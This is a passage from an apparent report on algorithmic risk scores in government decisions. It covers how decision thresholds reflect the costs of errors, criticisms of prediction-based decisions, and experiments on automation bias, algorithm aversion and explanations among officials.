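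Benefits officers probably differ most from pilots and plant operators in the feedback they get. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude can see it on the altimeter, and a plant operator can watch the pressure change. An officer who wrongly refuses a benefit may hear about it months later if the claimant challenges the decision, though a different team may handle the challenge. If the claimant gives up, the refusal looks like a correct one. An officer who approves a fraudulent claim may never find out.

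On Bainbridge's account of how people learn, this means years of deciding cases by hand may not produce the kind of expertise that pilots get from flying by hand. If so, automation may destroy less skill in an office than in a cockpit, because there was less to begin with, but the office also cannot count on its experienced staff to recognise a bad recommendation.

Offices can create some of the missing feedback themselves. The control group in DWP's advances scheme lets the department look for fraud that the model missed, but it does not reveal honest claimants whom officers wrongly refused. Finding them would require someone to reinvestigate a sample of refusals without knowing the first result.

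### Levels of automation in government

Researchers have begun to adapt these scales to public administration, where most algorithmic systems still rank near the bottom. *The use of algorithmic systems by public administrations*, a handbook chapter, describes most current applications as mainly informing officials.

*Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) uses a five-level scale by Simmler and Frischknecht. The machine offers options at level 1, acts with a person's approval at level 2, acts unless a person vetoes at level 3, acts and then informs someone at level 4, and acts entirely alone at level 5. The scale has a separate dimension for autonomy, meaning how far a system can learn and decide independently. This helps distinguish a program that applies fixed benefit rules from one that has learned from past cases, even if both pay claims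 without an officer.

Van Rooy also suggests which errors of judgment to expect at each level. If a system offers a city government a choice between a park, a commercial centre and housing, the policymaker may favour the option that appears first or the one that fits existing beliefs. A recent visit to a successful park might also influence the choice too much. Van Rooy proposes that the system offer varied options and explain how each serves the city's goals. Van Rooy bases these predictions on reasoning and offers no new data. The remedy suits planning better than benefits decisions, because an officer who has to establish whether a claimant lives alone does not need a wider range of options. A risk score alone falls below level 1 on this scale because it offers no options.

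In *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, Roehl (2022) sorts administrative decisions into six types, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions, according to how civil servants and algorithmic systems share the authority to decide. This is more precise than calling a decision semi-automated or fully automated, which would put an officer who investigates every flag in the same category as one who routinely clicks "approve". Even so, two officers with the same formal power to refuse a recommendation may use it very differently. In *Automated decision-making and good administration*, Roehl (2023) observed that semi-automated and fully automated decisions were becoming more common, but that few studies had explicitly examined how they relate to good administration.

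Governments that want to write such levels into policy can learn from industries that tried it earlier. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, listed levels in its design standard *Automation* (2003). Ten years later, as Jamieson and Skraaning recount, a working group reported to the FAA that several airlines had adopted rigid definitions of levels and then dropped them. Pilots could switch automatic functions on and off in different combinations, which did not fit on a single scale. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Drilling engineers had a similar experience, and when a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

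Benefit systems such as the advances scheme also combine functions that cannot be ranked in a single order. A ministry could avoid the airlines' mistake by describing, for each decision, what the program does, what the officer sees, and what happens to the claimant if the officer does nothing.

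## Why a risk estimate does not settle a decision

If a ministry wants its program to display "suspend payment" beside a risk score, someone has to choose the score at which the message appears. That choice depends on how much good it does to stop a fraudulent payment and how much harm it does to stop an honest one. People who agree about the probability of fraud can disagree about both, so data about past claims are not enough to make the choice.

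### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose an office must decide whether to act in a case, and *p* is the probability that the outcome it fears would occur if it did nothing. Acting gains *B* if the outcome would have occurred and costs *C* if it would not. Over many such cases, the average gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero, or in other words when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives the rule:

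*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The office can use this rule without putting a monetary value on a child's safety. It needs only the ratio of *B* to *C*, which is the largest number of unnecessary investigations it would accept for each necessary one.

In a hypothetical child-protection office, the top risk score means a 35% chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) gives 48% for the top score of a real tool in Colorado. This example assumes for now that removal is a sign that the child was in serious danger. If the office thinks the benefit of reaching such a child (*B*) is four times the harm of a needless investigation (*C*), the threshold is 20% and it investigates. If it thinks the two are equal, the threshold is 50% and it does not. The decision changes when *B* is about 1.9 times *C*. Two supervisors could therefore accept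 the same score and still disagree about whether to investigate, and analyzing the data more carefully would not show who was right.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high risk. They call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

An office that picks whichever threshold makes the model most accurate is in effect setting *B* equal to *C*, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Maximizing accuracy can also produce absurd results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers often prefer a measure called the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random person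 who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so an office that buys the model with the highest AUC still has to choose a threshold.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice the threshold may come from the budget. A team that can investigate 30 of every 100 reports will choose the 30 with the highest scores. If it loses staff the next year, the threshold rises, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad it is to miss an endangered child.

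The rule also explains why an office can reasonably use a score to choose whom to check but not whom to refuse. Consider a request for a benefit advance with a 12% probability of fraud. A check might delay an honest claimant by a day. If catching a fraud is worth 20 such delays, the threshold for checking is 1 in 21, or about 5%, so the office should check. Refusing the request on the score alone could leave an honest claimant without money for food. If that harm is as large as the benefit of catching a fraud, the threshold for refusing is 50%, so the office should not refuse. The thresholds differ because wrongly refusing an honest claimant does more harm than delaying one. The check also produces evidence about the claimant, which gives the officer a better estimate than 12% when deciding.

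### When the riskiest family is the wrong choice

So far *B* has been the same for every endangered child, but an investigation may help some families a great deal and others hardly at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigating one family would lower the risk to its child from 35% to 33%, perhaps because social workers already visit every week, while investigating another would lower the risk from 15% to 5%. Investigating a hundred families like the first would protect two children, and investigating a hundred like the second would protect ten. An office with time for only one investigation would do more good by choosing the family with the lower score.

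Let *p*₀ be the risk without an investigation, *p*₁ the risk with one, *H* the harm and *K* the burden that any investigation puts on a family. The office should investigate when (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H* is greater than *K*. If the harm is 20 times as bad as the burden, investigating the 35% family prevents harm worth 0.4*K* on average, which is less than the burden, while investigating the 15% family prevents harm worth 2*K*. The office should therefore investigate the 15% family and not the 35% family, even though a ranking by risk would put the 35% family first.

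Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of two students who are both likely to drop out of school. One is failing and the other is about to move to another city. Extra tutoring might keep the failing student in school but cannot stop the other from moving. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the Allegheny child-welfare tool, which can give a high score because of poverty or because of abuse. Money or practical help might solve the problem in a poor household, but the call worker cannot tell from the score whether the cause is poverty or abuse.

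*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, a 2019 paper on child-welfare screening, distinguishes tools that identify the riskiest cases from tools that identify the cases most responsive to intervention. Both aims are legitimate, but problems arise when an office buys a tool for finding the riskiest cases and assumes it has found the ones it can help most.

American unemployment offices estimated how long claimants would stay on benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and others, who had built a model that predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states. The predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Sending the people with the highest scores therefore made little better use of the services than choosing people at random.

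Offices mostly predict risk because the benefit of an investigation is much harder to estimate. Nobody can observe the same family both with and without an investigation, so analysts have to compare similar families that the office treated differently, ideally at random. If the office always investigates families with the top score, analysts have no uninvestigated families with that score for comparison. If caseworkers choose whom to visit partly on impressions they never record, the families they visit differ from the rest in ways the analysts cannot see.

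Past action can also distort the risk estimate. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted. Hospitals had been putting these patients in intensive care, which had lowered their risk. Anyone who used the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have wrongly concluded that asthma patients could.

Liu and colleagues accept that an office can have good reasons to choose by risk anyway. It may believe it should help the worst-off first, even if it could achieve more by helping others first. They ask only that the office defend this as a moral choice and not present it as efficiency.

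### Removal from home is not the same as harm

The child-protection example has so far equated removal from home with harm. Offices use removal as a measure because they know which children they removed but have no complete record of which children suffered abuse or neglect. According to Wang and colleagues, the Allegheny tool is meant to predict maltreatment but actually predicts placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years.

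A child whom an agency removed by mistake appears in such data as harmed, while a child whom nobody reports does not, however bad things are at home. Agencies also hold more data on families who use public services than on families who pay for private therapy, so a model may partly measure poverty. Flagging a family can bring scrutiny that leads to removal, in which case the prediction helps cause the outcome it predicted. DWP has a milder version of this problem because it counts an officer's refusal as a correct referral.

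Grimon and Mills defend using removal as the outcome to predict because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. They also checked the Colorado scores against hospital records that the developers had not used. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across ethnic groups, sexes and income levels. This is good evidence that the score contains information about harm, but it does not convert a probability of removal into a probability of serious harm. A 35% chance of removal might mean a 20% chance of serious harm or a 50% chance, and an office that set its threshold with harm in mind would need to know which.

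The facts that go into a score may be stand-ins too. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares caseworkers' written notes on cases in Washington State with their ratings of the same cases on a standard risk form, which more than 30 states have adopted. Caseworkers marked "no risk" on the form in 31.5% of the cases where their notes described an unsafe home. Some of these mismatches may be innocent, because a caseworker might have filled in the form and the notes at different times or with different questions in mind. More worryingly, the caseworker's judgment of how well the parents cooperated with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. Parents may refuse to cooperate because they have something to hide, or because a previous caseworker treated them badly.

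More data and better methods would improve predictions of removal, but removal would still be an imperfect measure of harm. A model that predicted past removals perfectly would also predict the mistaken ones.

### The case against decisions based on prediction

Wang and colleagues combine these problems into a general argument. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes programs that apply written benefit rules. It arguably also excludes DWP's advances model, since a request is already honest or fraudulent when the model scores it.

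Developers usually promise that such systems will be accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems fail by these standards for reasons inherent in the approach, which better design cannot remove. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and examined eight of the most consequential against seven objections, finding at least some evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, whereas at present critics have to prove harm.

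Their evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they have only partial or circumstantial evidence for all seven findings. They attribute such gaps in general to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose the eight systems for the severity of the decisions and how widely organisations used them, so the results may not apply to a tool that decides which restaurant to inspect first. But moving the burden of proof seems reasonable for public bodies, which must already justify their use of power and whose claimants cannot go elsewhere.

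Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for prediction in 2015. As Wang and colleagues recount it, they compared some policy problems to deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the chance of rain, and everyone knows what it does if it rains, so a forecast is enough to decide. Their main real example was hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Some patients die within a year of the operation, too soon to gain much from it. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year to people who would benefit. But 38,533 patients who would have survived would have to wait.

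Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation averted, nearly four people would lose their operation because of a wrong prediction, though they say this objection would be weaker if the model reallocated operations only from the riskiest 1%. Their count leaves out the patients who would get those operations instead. If those patients benefited as much as the survivors who had to wait would have, the exchange would be a clear gain. The more serious objection is that Kleinberg and colleagues assumed this equal benefit by treating patients with the same risk of death as having the same to gain. A patient in severe pain might reasonably accept a high risk for a few good months.

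The surgery example works well because risk and benefit are closely connected. A patient who dies within weeks cannot enjoy a new hip for years. Checking a benefit advance is fairly similar to the decision to carry an umbrella, because the check does not change whether the request was fraudulent. Child protection is much less similar, because an investigation is meant to change what happens to the child. Even so, giving social workers the score in the Colorado trial reduced children's injury-related hospital admissions by 21%, though the workers did not simply follow it. This result supports showing scores to decision-makers much more than it supports deciding by score alone.

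A fair comparison also has to include what the office would do without a model. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that ordinary eligibility rules are crude, that officials seldom test them, and that organised groups lobby to put their own members first. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test such rules, and that the public can at least understand and argue about them. Early in the pandemic, American health authorities offered COVID-19 vaccines by category. They used age because it predicted death, but they put healthcare workers near the front partly to recognise the risks those workers had taken. A ranking by predicted death would not have reflected that reason.

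### Does seeing a score change how people weigh risk?

The usual defence of decision support is that the program estimates the risk and the official separately decides how much the risk matters. That separation holds only if seeing the estimate does not affect how much weight the official gives to risk.

It is difficult to test whether risk scores shift a judge's values. If she detains more people after seeing the scores, she may have come to believe that these defendants are more dangerous, or she may have become less willing to tolerate danger. Only the second would be a shift in her values. Asking her to estimate the risk before she decides does not help, because the question itself would make her think about risk.

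Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, avoided this problem by having some people predict risk and others make decisions. They recruited 2,140 members of the public in the United States through an online marketplace. About half read profiles of criminal defendants, and the rest read applications for government home-improvement loans. In each group, some participants saw a program's risk estimate, without a recommendation, and others saw no estimate. About a quarter of participants predicted the risk for 40 people. The others decided whether to release or detain 30 defendants, or whether to approve or reject 30 loan applicants.

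Green and Chen used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as a measure of how risky decision-makers thought that person was. They calculated it separately for participants who had and had not seen the program's estimate, so that they could compare decisions at the same level of perceived risk. If the estimate only informed people's judgments of risk, a defendant whom participants saw as a 40% risk should have been equally likely to go to jail in both groups.

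The estimates made participants' predictions more accurate, but they also changed how participants weighed risk when making decisions. In the loans task, participants became more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk. In the pretrial task, participants' willingness to detain rose more steeply as perceived risk increased. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the estimates had improved predictions without changing this weighting. Compared with that simulation, the change in weighting reduced government lending by 8.3% and increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

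The loans result is the more convincing of the two. Participants who made decisions did not state their own risk estimates, and without the program's number they probably differed more in how risky they thought a given defendant was. The average prediction would then describe each of them less well, and that alone can make decisions look less sensitive to risk. Showing everyone the same number would reduce these differences and make decisions look more sensitive to risk, even if nobody's values had changed. This explanation fits the loans result less well, because there the shift was towards caution at every level of risk.

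The participants were also not officials, and no defendant went to jail. Green and Chen argue that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people, but the evidence from real offices is mixed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. This differs from the problem in the experiment, because a judge who has already decided to be strict does not need a score to change her values. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Grimon and Mills found no increase in investigations of high-scoring children, and suggest that workers were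 considering how much good a visit would do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools in criminal courts have so far changed judges' decisions about pretrial release and sentences only slightly, if at all.

An office therefore cannot assume that the official's role and the program's will stay separate, though a shift towards caution is not inevitable. Before introducing a tool, the office could test for such a shift by repeating Green and Chen's experiment with its own staff and old case files.

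### Which objections would better prediction answer?

Some objections to risk scores are complaints about today's models, and others would apply to any model.

| Objection | Would better prediction remove it? |
|---|---|
| The score is often wrong | Yes, as far as anyone can predict the outcome |
| The model learned from a different place or time | Yes, if the office retrains and tests it on local cases |
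| Errors fall more heavily on one group | Partly |
| The predicted outcome is not the one that matters | No, the office needs a better measure of harm |
| The riskiest cases are not those that would benefit most | No, the office needs evidence about the effect of acting |
| Seeing a score changes how officials weigh risk | No, and a more trusted score might have a larger effect |
| The person concerned cannot understand or contest the score | No, and a more complex model might make this harder |
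| Nobody with the authority to do so has set *B* and *C* | No |

A risk estimate can be seriously wrong when its data come from another place or time. Wang and colleagues report that some American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, in places where the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to develop it. A threshold that made sense for the original data would lead these courts to detain too many people. Using local data could largely correct this.

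Differences in error rates between groups are harder to deal with. If two groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect model whose scores mean the same thing for both will generally produce false alarms at different rates. Better prediction reduces the number of people affected, but the conflict between consistent scores and equal false alarm rates disappears completely only when the model makes no mistakes.

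If prediction were perfect, *p* would always be 0 or 1 and every threshold in between would lead to the same decision, so the dispute over *B* and *C* would also matter much less. Current tools are far less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Liu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used detailed survey data to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Machine learning did about as well as simple models with a few well-chosen variables. Later interviews with the families suggested that the data lacked much of what had shaped their lives. A more capable model could use case notes that existing scores leave out, but it would still lack any information that nobody recorded.

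An official who could predict outcomes perfectly would still need to know what the office is trying to achieve. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, imagine an employment adviser who knows exactly how training would change each job seeker's chances. If the only aim is to get people into work, she can choose whom to train on that basis. But the government may also want to encourage particular groups to gain qualifications, and she cannot act on that aim unless someone tells her about it. If she is free to override the system, she may apply her own priorities instead, and the government loses control of its policy.

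Several parties could claim the right to set *B* and *C*. A legislature has the best democratic claim, but it seldom states its wishes as a ratio. A ministry can turn the law into a threshold, and an officer can see circumstances that neither the legislature nor the ministry foresaw. The developer has the weakest claim but may end up making the choice, because agencies that buy these systems often do not realise that they are delegating policy, as Wang and colleagues warn. Liu and colleagues note that a table for turning Public Safety Assessment scores into recommendations has circulated widely among American courts, though it is unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

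A ministry could publish its ratio and the reasons for it, which would also help it explain its decisions to the people affected. Legislators could then debate whether one missed child outweighs four needless investigations. But a single ratio would count a needless visit to a settled household the same as one to a mother who has just fled a violent partner and fears losing her children. An officer who knew the family's circumstances would have good reason to depart from the ratio.

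## Trust, and how people treat algorithmic advice in experiments

Officers can override a risk score for good or bad reasons. An office can easily count overrides because its computers store both the recommendation and the decision, but the count is very weak evidence of whether the overrides improved decisions.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a program recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. Officials override it in 50 cases. Because only two answers are possible, each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with an error.

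| What officials do | Errors corrected | Errors created | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Override 50, mostly wrong advice | 40 | 10 | 930 (93%) |
| Override 50, mostly right advice | 10 | 40 | 870 (87%) |
| Override 50 at random | 5 | 45 | 860 (86%) |

The override rate is 5% in each of the last three rows, yet accuracy ranges from 86% to 93%. Officials who correct ten errors and create forty have some skill, because they find twice as many errors as they would by picking cases at random, but they still make the decisions worse. To improve on the program, they have to be right in more than half of their overrides.

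Improving decisions by overriding a program gets harder as the program becomes more accurate. If the program were right in 980 of 1,000 cases, 50 overrides would lower overall accuracy even if they corrected all 20 errors, because the other 30 would replace correct recommendations with wrong ones.

Accuracy also ignores how bad each error is, so 40 corrected overpayments might not be worth 10 wrongly refused claims.

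Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires knowing the right answer, which offices often never learn. Experimenters can set the right answer in advance, although some of the best-known experiments with officials use tasks that have no right answer.

### What trust rests on

Officials rarely understand a program well enough to work out when it will fail. In such situations people let trust guide them, as Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that shaped much of the later research. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. They described three bases for it:

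- Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it.
- Process is how the system works, and whether that method suits the task.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

A child-protection worker might know that high-scoring families often turn out to have serious problems (performance), but not which facts produce the score (process). She might also suspect that managers bought the tool to reduce visits (purpose). More accurate predictions would strengthen only her trust in the tool's performance. If the score was designed for choosing which families to visit, and her office began using it as grounds for removing children, she would have good reason to trust it less even though it was as accurate as before.

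Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation where it is unsuitable and "disuse" for rejecting automation that could have helped. For simplicity, they treat reliance as all or nothing, but they acknowledge that it is often a matter of degree. For example, an officer might ignore the recommended decision but let a high score determine how long she spends on the file.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

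Skitka, Mosier and other psychologists, mainly studying aviation, used the term automation bias for one kind of misuse, in which people follow a system's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer pays a claim with an obviously forged payslip because the program did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a flagged claim although the file shows that the claimant is entitled to it.

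Alon-Barkat and Busuioc draw two causes from this research: people think automated systems are superior, and they avoid demanding mental work. Telling officials about a program's error rate might help with the first but would do little for a tired official.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People forgave human errors more readily, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). It also describes a well-known 2019 paper with the opposite result, in which people preferred advice from an algorithm.

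Reluctance to use an algorithm is not always a mistake. An official who is wary of a tool that her office has never tested may be sensible. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out that researchers sometimes use the term "algorithm aversion" even when nobody knows whether the algorithm or the person performs better. The causes they list include a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort, a belief that experts have knowledge the algorithm lacks, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. Evidence of good performance might change an official's mind about the last two, but it does not give her back control.

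Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a person and see no need for individual treatment. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and humans by 0.50 otherwise. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and to resist it for job interviews and medical diagnosis.

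This is close to the pattern of offices that accept a fraud score but refuse an automated decision. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* has more telling results, for tasks that people thought called for individual treatment. With outliers removed, people preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations where AI was more capable than humans and by 0.36 where it was not, so greater capability did not make people any more favorable to AI for these tasks.

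Results vary widely around these averages. Even where both conditions for preferring AI held, Qin and colleagues' estimates imply that a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans. Few of the studies concerned government, and the studies compared AI with a human, not with an official advised by AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

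### Three experiments on dismissing a teacher

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to see whether automation bias occurs in public administration. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

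The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources of evidence always conflicted. A participant who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score over the written evaluations. If there were automation bias, more participants would do this when the score came from an algorithm.

The participants in the first two experiments, in February and March 2020, were ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The second also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's name, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. The third repeated the design with civil servants in February 2021. The table shows the percentage of participants who dismissed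 the lowest-scoring teacher.

| | Study 1 (605 citizens) | Study 2 (904 citizens) | Study 3 (1,345 civil servants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Score from human experts | 11.9 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Dutch name | | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Moroccan name | | 12.3 | 5.0 |

The comparisons by name include only participants of Dutch descent.

None of the experiments showed automation bias. Citizens treated the algorithm and the experts alike, and civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. At least 77% of each group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

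This finding eases concern about blind deference, but it does not show that participants relied on the score appropriately. Most preferred a few sentences from a personnel officer, even though they had read that the score was 95% accurate. If that figure was true, many may have dismissed the wrong teacher, but the task had no right answer against which to check their decisions.

The second study's evidence for selective adherence is weaker than it first looks. About 47 of 383 participants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 35 of 409 for the Dutch name. This difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Nearly all of it came from participants who thought human experts had produced the scores. Among participants who saw an algorithm's score, 11.6% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan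 name and 10.6% the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two kinds of adviser and concluded that the bias applies to both, but the study offers little direct evidence of it for algorithms.

The design also cannot distinguish selective adherence from plain discrimination, because the teacher with the lowest score always had the Moroccan name. A participant who would have dismissed El Amrani regardless of the score would look like someone following the score selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen on American defendants that supports their interpretation. Participants followed an algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one.

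Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch tax officials using an algorithm had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud, and the government had resigned over it weeks earlier. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the experts, which fits this explanation.

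Civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair, especially because they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the reaction was more likely genuine, though they cannot tell how long it would last.

### Advice that matches an official's own view

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested officials on a task closer to their own work. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to help seal off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to go.

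The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place would seem right to a professional. After a cash-machine robbery, this was the place near the motorway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars. For each crime, the researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason, in a 2×2 design. The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

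| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected place | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their professional judgment, and they were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought. Their evidence is stronger for trust than for behaviour, because they analysed whether trust predicted following but did not directly report how often officers followed each kind of recommendation. Officers still rated advice that did not match their judgment above the middle of the scale, so they did not dismiss it.

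Trusting advice more because one agrees with it can be rational. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time and a program is right 80% of the time when choosing between two places, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right in about 90% of cases. When they disagree, the program is right in about 63%. The officer should therefore trust the program less when it contradicts her but still follow it, and she errs only if she treats disagreement as sufficient reason to override it.

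Agreement is weaker evidence if the program was trained on officers' past decisions, because it may repeat their mistakes. Selten and colleagues especially worry about this case. An officer may catch errors that look odd to her, but she is unlikely to notice the error when the program sends patrols to a neighbourhood she already wrongly suspects, and a fairer program might not change her mind.

Zhong and Xu found something similar among 322 Chinese emergency officials, in an experiment published in *Risk Analysis*. They varied whether an AI recommendation matched the way officials reason and whether it expressed empathy. Matching their reasoning made officials much more willing to adopt the recommendation, while empathy had a smaller separate effect. Zhong and Xu suggest that familiar reasoning gives officials a justification they can defend if a decision goes wrong. If so, an official might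 adopt a recommendation because it is easy to justify, even when a less familiar one would save more people.

### Do explanations help?

In the Dutch police experiment, explaining the recommendations had no statistically significant effect on trust, although explanations seem an obvious way to help officials spot mistakes. The explanations were only a sentence or two long, for example that robbery suspects often flee by the motorway, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

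Longer explanations did no better in another Dutch study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025). Twelve retired police officers and 180 members of the public chose where to send patrols in eight rounds. They made a first choice, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then made a final one. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both. The researchers had decided in advance which choices were correct and had made the assistant wrong in half the rounds.

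No form of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust. The retired officers made the right final choice in about four of eight rounds, and the public in about three. Officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust in the assistant than the others did (an average of 61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but they didn't make better choices. Each group had only three officers, so the difference in trust may be due to chance. The result for the public is based on far more people, who rated visual explanations as more useful than no explanation but chose no better with them.

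Twelve participants, all members of the public, said that when an explanation was difficult they followed the assistant, because working out whether it was right took too much effort. Busy caseworkers might do the same if their office added a page of reasons to every risk score.

Explanations may also fail because they cover only the information the program used. An explanation can show that a family's score is high because of three earlier reports, but not that a hostile neighbour made all three. The caseworker has to know that already or find it out. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, therefore treat explanation as one influence among several. They suggest that a good explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or check it against something else.

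### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether people with relevant training use advice better. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

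In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated that 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets followed it.

The cadets also responded to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed their answers at about the same rate in both cases.

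Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they stress that they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after they accounted for group membership. Skill at the task may matter more. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

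They also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials, meaning they kept their own answer when the AI was correct. This figure is probably far too high. The calculation appears to include people whose first answer was already correct and so had nothing to change, because its number of trials is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, and gives some reason to hope that people who are good at a task can resist bad recommendations.

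### What a short experiment can miss

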